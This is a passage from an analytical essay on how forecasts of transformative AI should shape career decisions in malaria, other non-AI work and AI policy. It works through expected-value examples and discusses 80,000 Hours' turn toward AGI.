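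Delaney tentatively recommends that people plan for the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. That date is about the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's forecast, roughly 2033 on Ord's and roughly 2044 on the expert panel's median answers, so people who follow the same rule can plan for dates about fifteen years apart. A reader of the post wanted a grid of particular projects and dates instead of general considerations, because people still have to work out for themselves how those considerations apply to what they might do.

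### Do the same reasons apply outside AI?

**The level of danger.** Greenblatt counts the greater danger of short timelines as a reason to work on them, since there is more risk to remove. But the graduate in the malaria job can expect to lose more of her results when the danger is greater. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe were 70% on short timelines and 90% on long ones, the good she does after AI arrives would be worth about 29% more on long timelines, other things being equal. She would also have more years to work before AI arrived. Taylor and MacAskill's products don't apply to her estimate, because a child who escapes malaria benefits whether or not humanity reaches a near-best future.

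AI safety is a small field that will probably grow, but malaria programmes have been large for decades, and their size depends mainly on health budgets. The graduate therefore has no reason to think she would have three times as much effect on malaria before 2029. Health work might even become more neglected if AI is close, since donors and staff may leave it for AI, as some effective altruists already have.

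In *tlevin's Quick takes* (2025), Levin argued that considering neglectedness often confuses this kind of decision, and that people should look at existing projects and ask whether they could improve on them. Michael Dickens replied that he still finds neglectedness a strong guide. Assessing projects directly is unusually practical for malaria because researchers have measured what an extra bed net achieves.

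A person's influence may depend more on how much disease remains than on how many others are fighting it. In the forecast cited earlier, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria kill over three times as many people in 2050 if AI progress is slow as if it is rapid. Someone who could prevent the same share of those deaths in either case would prevent over three times as many if progress is slow. But by then health ministries may have used up the cheapest ways of saving lives, and the remaining deaths would be harder to prevent.

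**Predictability.** An AI safety researcher has to predict the world in which powerful AI arrives, which is easier if it arrives soon. Someone doing slow work on malaria, such as developing a vaccine for 2045, has to predict the world of 2045, which is harder if AI arrives soon. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, it will have had fifteen years by then to change laboratories, governments and health services. If AI develops slowly, the vaccine researcher has to allow only for more familiar changes, such as drug resistance and falling aid. Timelines make little difference to how well someone delivering bed nets next year can predict the conditions they will face.

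**Growth in resources.** Taylor and MacAskill estimate that effective altruism's resources have grown by 10 to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the movement would have two to six times as much to spend. For people trying to prevent an AI takeover, the extra money would arrive before the most important period. Malaria has no such period, and later funding can't help children who die before it arrives. The movement might also spend most of the increase on AI, and government aid for health has been shrinking recently.

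The graduate's own progress is a better reason to expect her to have more influence if AI develops slowly. Suppose her influence doubles every ten years, so she does 10 units of good in her first decade, 20 in her second and 40 in her third. If AI ends her usefulness after ten years, she does 14% of the good she could have done in thirty. If her influence had stayed constant, she would have done a third.

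Some organisations grow the same way. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to help people give part of their income to the world's poorest. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord says they have had thousands of times the effect he would have had alone. If membership had grown at a constant percentage rate from the two founders, it would have reached about 800 after twelve years, and over nine-tenths of the present members would have joined in the last five. An organisation like this gains far more from five extra years than a net programme of fixed size does.

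**Payoff time.** In the discussion of his essay, Ord explained that he chose his definition of transformative AI to find the date by which people need to have had their "AI-related impact", such as solving alignment. Malaria work has no single deadline of this kind. His 80% for the book assumes that the book is worthless if AI arrives first, but a programme to train malaria nurses might still be useful for years in a muddled future. If a share s of its value survives an early arrival, then with Ord's 1 in 5 chance,

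share kept = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − s)

which is 90% when s is a half.

The same formula can also make a project look safer than it is. Researchers might finish a vaccine in 2031, before transformative AI, and expect it to protect children until 2060. If AI produces a much better one in 2035, their vaccine loses most of its expected benefit even though they finished in time. Slow futures help both the nurses and the vaccine, and help more the longer the benefits take to arrive. One commenter on Ord's essay reported seeing almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon.

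**AI tools.** Better tools would let the graduate do more in the later years of a slow future, but they would also help everyone else. Suppose AI makes every malaria researcher three times as productive, and each doubling of the field's total effort brings the same gain, as in the earlier formula for AI safety. The graduate's output and the field's would both triple, so she would add exactly as much as before. But if bed nets are still scarce, helping to deliver three times as many would protect roughly three times as many children, however productive her colleagues were.

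A slow future would also give her more years in which AI can help her without replacing her. But if tools will soon triple her output, it may be better to leave some research until she has them. That would make her present work less valuable, even if the tools help her do more over her whole career.

Greenblatt's point about transfer applies at least as well to malaria as to AI. Someone who buys bed nets because AI might arrive in 2030 will save the same children even if it arrives in 2060. But a thirty-year research programme may achieve nothing if AI arrives in 2030.

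### Why Levin's weights don't fit malaria

Levin's weights combine the importance of decisions about AI with people's influence on those decisions. If the graduate applied these weights to malaria, she would be assuming that 44% of what she could ever do about the disease comes before 2029. She would also be valuing a year of malaria work after 2036 less because more people will be working on AI by then.

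She needs weights based on how much harm malaria will do in each year, how much of it she could prevent and whether the work will still require her. In the simplest version, every year counts equally until AI makes her work useless. Suppose she considers a master's in public health that, like Levin's degree, takes two years and makes her 40% more effective afterwards, over a thirty-year career. If p is the yearly chance that AI ends the usefulness of her work, then

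cost of the degree = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²

gain from the degree = 0.4 × [(1 − p)³ + … + (1 − p)³⁰]

If p is 5% a year, she loses the equivalent of 1.9 years of work by getting the degree and gains 5.2, so she should get it. She should skip it only if p is above about 15%, which would make AI more likely than not to end her usefulness within five years. If malaria were also declining by 3% a year for other reasons, early work would count for slightly more and the threshold would fall to about 13%.

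The advice differs from Levin's partly because the graduate benefits from her degree for longer, and partly because malaria work isn't three times as valuable before 2029. For an animal campaigner who hopes to influence the values of AI systems, Levin's weights may suit the work that depends on decisions about AI, but they don't suit her efforts to get hens out of cages.

Slow futures probably give people more influence through most work outside AI. The work has more time to produce results, the people doing it become more capable, and a catastrophe is less likely to wipe out what they achieve. The size of the advantage is much less certain. Forethought, Levin and Ord give no figures for malaria or farm animals, so their estimates don't test how neglected those problems will be, whether their funding will grow or how much AI tools will raise one person's contribution. The advantage is likely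 to be largest for vaccine research and for organisations that grow over decades, and it is small for someone buying bed nets this year.

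## How should someone choosing a career use this?

Suppose the graduate is choosing between two careers of up to forty years. In option A, she trains for eight years and then does one unit of good a year. In option B, she starts work at once and does half a unit a year. The sum counts nothing she does after transformative AI arrives:

good from A = years before AI − 8 (zero if AI arrives during the training)

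good from B = 0.5 × years before AI

| AI arrives in | Option A | Option B | Later timelines | Earlier timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 30% | 50% |
| Year 15 | 7 | 7.5 | 40% | 40% |
| Year 40 | 32 | 20 | 30% | 10% |

With the later timelines, option A does 12.4 expected units of good and option B does 9.75. Option B does 2.5 units more than option A if AI arrives in year 5 and 0.5 more if it arrives in year 15. Those two outcomes have a combined 70% chance, but option A does 12 units more if AI arrives in year 40. With the earlier timelines, option B does slightly more expected good, 6.25 units against 6.0. If she keeps year 15 at 40%, training (option A) does more expected good as long as she gives year 40 more than about a 12% chance.

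The harshest assumption here is that AI makes her work worthless on the day it arrives. Her work might instead keep some of its value, either because malaria persists or because she can use her skills on another problem. If it keeps more than about 2%, option A is better even with the earlier timelines, because she can use the training in all the years that remain. But a narrow qualification may transfer badly. If option A's skills are worth nothing after AI arrives and option B's keep 10% of their value, option B is better, by 7.6 to 6.0.

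Benefits that last after AI arrives change the answer only if one career's results last better than the other's. If a child saved under either option goes on living after AI arrives, both totals rise by the same proportion. But with the earlier timelines, option A's results need to be worth only about 4% more per unit to match the other option.

People also learn at work. If option B's half unit rises to three quarters after eight years on the job, option B comes out ahead even with the later timelines, by 12.85 to 12.4. So before the graduate worries about forecasts, she should ask people in the field whether they needed the training to become good at the job.

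### What career advisers now recommend

*The career and the community* (2019) advised most effective altruists to spend at least the first few years of their careers building career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that make later work more effective. Advisers have since put more emphasis on acting soon.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI. It argued that AGI might come soon, that few people were working on the risks, and that people could still influence AGI before laws and norms settled. Until January 2026, its article *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* referred to "AGI by 2030". The article now refers to the next decade, and a note explains that 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

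80,000 Hours admitted that the change would leave areas outside AI more neglected, because it would do little or no research on careers in them. About 12 of its 38 main podcast episodes in 2024 were about AI, and it planned to raise that share to around 80% over the next two years.

Many of the comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement were critical. One person who works on AI full-time thought a central organisation shouldn't commit entirely to one cause when it's so uncertain which matters most. An organiser of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago expected the group to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. Others wanted a separate brand for AI careers, so the old one could keep helping people who hadn't chosen a cause. Staff replied that building a new audience would take time they might not have. When someone asked what would happen to the organisation's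 reputation if AI progress levelled off, a staff member answered that a plateau would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world.

Another staff member wrote that the case for saving lives from malaria was still strong. 80,000 Hours was therefore arguing that AI work matters more than malaria work, without claiming that AI makes malaria work less valuable.

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board. According to *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), that year's AI models had improved faster than the board's manager expected. The manager now thinks transformative AI is quite likely by 2040 and a plateau very unlikely. The board still lists junior jobs in those areas, mainly because they teach skills that people might later use in AI work.

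But a plateau is only one of the futures in which malaria work keeps its value. The manager's claim that AI work is now urgent and neglected is a better argument, because it holds in several of those futures.

The manager also answers the objection that some people are better suited to other work, arguing that a person's fit usually depends on the type of role, since every area needs operations, strategy and communications. This is true for an accountant, but much less so for someone who has spent fifteen years studying insecticide resistance in mosquitoes.

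80,000 Hours acknowledges that it could be wrong and links to other job boards, including those of Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours board, has explained that its jobs are selected for people who expect transformative AI in the coming years. Its listings are therefore not meant for someone who doesn't share that expectation.

### Why a graduate and an official should plan for different dates

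In a May 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios for career planning:

- AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030.
- Bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s.
- Present methods run out or become too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

Todd thinks established people can focus on the shortest of these timelines, because they are already useful and have less to gain from further preparation. A new student might not graduate before AGI arrives. He estimates that someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential government position might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Younger people should therefore generally plan for somewhat later dates, even though they may be ready too late to help.

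He says the best year to aim for is when a person's growing ability to help crosses the falling leverage of AI work. This can't be literally right, because ability and leverage have different units, so the crossing point depends on how the graph is drawn. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone choosing a career should aim for the year in which ability × leverage is highest. If her ability rises tenfold over ten years, or about 26% a year, she should aim later unless leverage falls by more than about 21% a year. An official whose ability grows by 3% a year should aim sooner if leverage falls by more than about 3% a year.

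However, Todd's comparison uses someone who succeeded. If one entrant in ten reaches a position with ten times the influence and the other nine gain nothing, average influence grows 1.9-fold over the decade, or about 7% a year. In that case, even a modest fall in leverage is a reason for the graduate to start sooner. She needs to know how often people like her get such positions, but Todd gives no figure.

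### What is best for a group

So far, the graduate has chosen as if nobody else would react to her choice. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calls this "single-player" thinking and recommends that members of a community ask which division of roles among them would do the most good.

Suppose an epidemiologist and a lawyer are filling two posts, one in AI policy and one in malaria. The epidemiologist would do 10 units of good in the policy post and 8 in the malaria post. The lawyer would do 9 in policy and 3 in malaria. Although the epidemiologist is better at AI policy, the two do more good in total if the lawyer takes the policy post (9 + 8 = 17 units) than if the epidemiologist does (10 + 3 = 13).

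This works only if the lawyer would take the policy job and there is only one. With two policy posts, both should go into policy and do 19 units. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* recommends this kind of reasoning when people coordinate closely to fill a limited number of positions. Otherwise, each person should do whatever adds most given what others are doing. Malaria programmes and AI policy groups mostly hire separately, so the graduate can't assume that someone will take the job she leaves.

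The number of people already preparing for a future also matters. Suppose a group of 100 gives early AI a 60% chance and late AI 40%, and the stakes are equal. If each doubling of a team adds the same amount, as in the earlier formula for AI safety, one more person adds an amount proportional to

probability of that future / number of people preparing for it

If 90 people are preparing for early AI and 10 for late AI, the next recruit does six times as much good by preparing for late AI, even though she thinks early AI is more likely. The two options do equal good when 60 people are preparing for early AI and 40 for late AI. The group can therefore cover both futures while each member specialises in one. Fit and seniority help decide who does what, with experienced officials working on the next two years and students on later years.

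A participant in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* used a similar idea to defend work outside AI. The participant wrote that organisations in other areas act as a hedge, since a dramatic AI transition may never happen, and that they should plan for an ordinary future. This is a reason for some people to do that work, but it doesn't mean the graduate should, because governments and large funders already pay many people to fight malaria.

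### When hedging costs too much

A person who copies the group's mixture in her own career may do less good. Suppose early AI has a 60% chance and late AI 40%, and she has three plans:

| Plan | Good if AI is early | Good if AI is late | Expected good | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for early AI | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 12 |
| Prepare for late AI | 0 | 12 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Split her time | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 8 |

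"Regret" here means how much more good she could have done if she had known what would happen. Splitting her time gives her the smallest possible regret and guarantees that she does some good, but it has the lowest expected value because she never becomes very good at either job.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord describes choosing a plan to minimise regret as a common mistake people make about timelines. Someone whose project becomes obsolete may feel like a "chump", he says, but that doesn't make the original decision wrong.

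A group spreads its people out because each extra person on the same task adds less. If someone choosing a career doesn't find that each extra hour on the same work adds less, she has no such reason to divide her time. Hedging can still be worthwhile when it takes little time. For example, she could work on malaria and take an AI course one evening a week, which might show her that she has a talent for AI.

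### A mid-career malaria specialist

A 45-year-old who monitors insecticide resistance in several countries, for example, does work that helps people within a few years, so AI reduces its value only slightly. The main question for her is whether something else matters more.

Whether an experienced malaria specialist would do more good in AI policy depends largely on how much of her ability would carry over. Suppose an experienced person in AI policy does five times as much good as she does now. If she would be a quarter as effective as that person, she would do 1.25 times as much good by moving, but if she would be only a fifth as effective, she would do no more good than she does now. It also matters who would replace her. The malaria programme loses little if a trained colleague is ready to take over, but her leaving could do it great harm if she is the only person who can interpret the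 data.

Todd has seen people move into AI work within months, while Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, lists a major career change among the actions that take years to pay off. Both can be right, because someone may find a job within months but need years to become good at it. Someone with experience in disease monitoring might lose less by moving to biosecurity than to AI, because that experience would be useful there. 80,000 Hours still lists biosecurity jobs at every level.

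She could also keep using her malaria expertise in her current job and donate to AI safety. Todd reports that METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. He argues that extra money would help METR hire people and pay for computing power. Still, he expects most people to have more impact by changing careers if they can.

One commenter on the 2025 announcement argued that the case for sending new people into AI doesn't imply that people established in other fields should switch. That seems like the right starting assumption for her, but she should test it by applying for a few jobs. An offer from an employer who can't find anyone else with her skills would be a strong reason to reconsider, while a series of rejections would be a reason to stay.

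She should also reconsider if her malaria work becomes less useful. The Against Malaria Foundation employee who found AGI timelines irrelevant to daily work was following progress on vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives, which spread chosen genes through wild mosquito populations. If one of these is about to replace the methods she works on, or her programme loses its funding, she has less to lose by leaving.

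### A student choosing between medicine and AI policy

Medicine resembles option A because a student needs long training before she can do much good. If she starts in 2026 and the example's figures fit her, training does more good than starting work at once only if AI arrives after 2042. Ord thinks it will probably arrive sooner, while the expert panel's median answers suggest later. But even someone who agrees with Ord might do best to train, because option A does so much more good in the futures where AI arrives very late.

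However, AI policy doesn't fully match option B, because the influential official in Todd's comparison also needed ten years. The student should compare what she could do in each career after three, ten and twenty years. She gains a lot by starting early in policy if she could soon draft rules that a government will use, but little if she would spend her first three years taking notes at meetings.

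She also needs to find out how well her training would transfer. A doctor could later work on pandemic policy, and much of medicine consists of physical work, personal contact and messy judgement, which Todd expects to be harder to automate, according to Qureshi's summary of the interview. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy, worked on evidence-based policy and later led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her career shows that people can change fields, but we can't tell from one success how many people fail.

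The student can test her fit for AI policy before she commits to medicine. Todd suggests taking a short course, talking to people in the field, applying for fellowships and producing a piece of work to show employers. He warns that many of these jobs are very competitive. If she gets no offers, he recommends spending a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere. A medical degree could partly serve that purpose.

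A good fellowship offer should make her reconsider medicine, especially if the medical school will hold her place for a year. If she chooses medicine, she should revisit the choice before committing to several more years of specialist training. By then she will know whether AI companies have automated their research, as in Todd's shortest scenario, and whether hospitals still want as many junior doctors. If she chooses policy and hasn't been given more responsibility after two years, medicine may again be the better option.

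### A researcher with a ten-year project

A researcher might have donors who pay for a malaria project that will do 100 units of good when it ends in ten years, but nothing before then. If AI has a 5% chance each year of making the project useless before it ends, its expected value is about 60 units. She could instead publish a usable result worth 30 units after four years and finish with one worth 60. The extra work would reduce the total from 100 units to 90, but the expected value would still be about 60.

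Suppose there is also a 10% chance each year that the donors stop paying. The expected value falls to about 21 units for the original project and about 29 for the project in stages. At least on these figures, the risk of losing her donors is a better reason to produce an early result than AI is.

She therefore needs to ask her donors how firmly they are committed. She also needs to work out which parts of the project would be useful on their own, and how much of the result would still be useful after an early AI transition. A long record of how malaria spreads through a region might still help an AI system in 2036, because no system can go back and collect missing measurements. A search for a new drug is riskier, since AI might find a better one first.

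Her donors can hedge more easily than she can, because they can pay one team for results in two years and another for results in ten, while she would have to divide her attention. She should consider shortening or stopping the project if AI tools finish in weeks a stage she had planned to spend years on, unless the time saved lets her reach a useful result much sooner. She should also reconsider if her funding isn't renewed or if a rival is likely to finish first. A forecast that AGI will arrive a year earlier than expected matters less, unless it greatly raises the chance that AGI arrives before her results.
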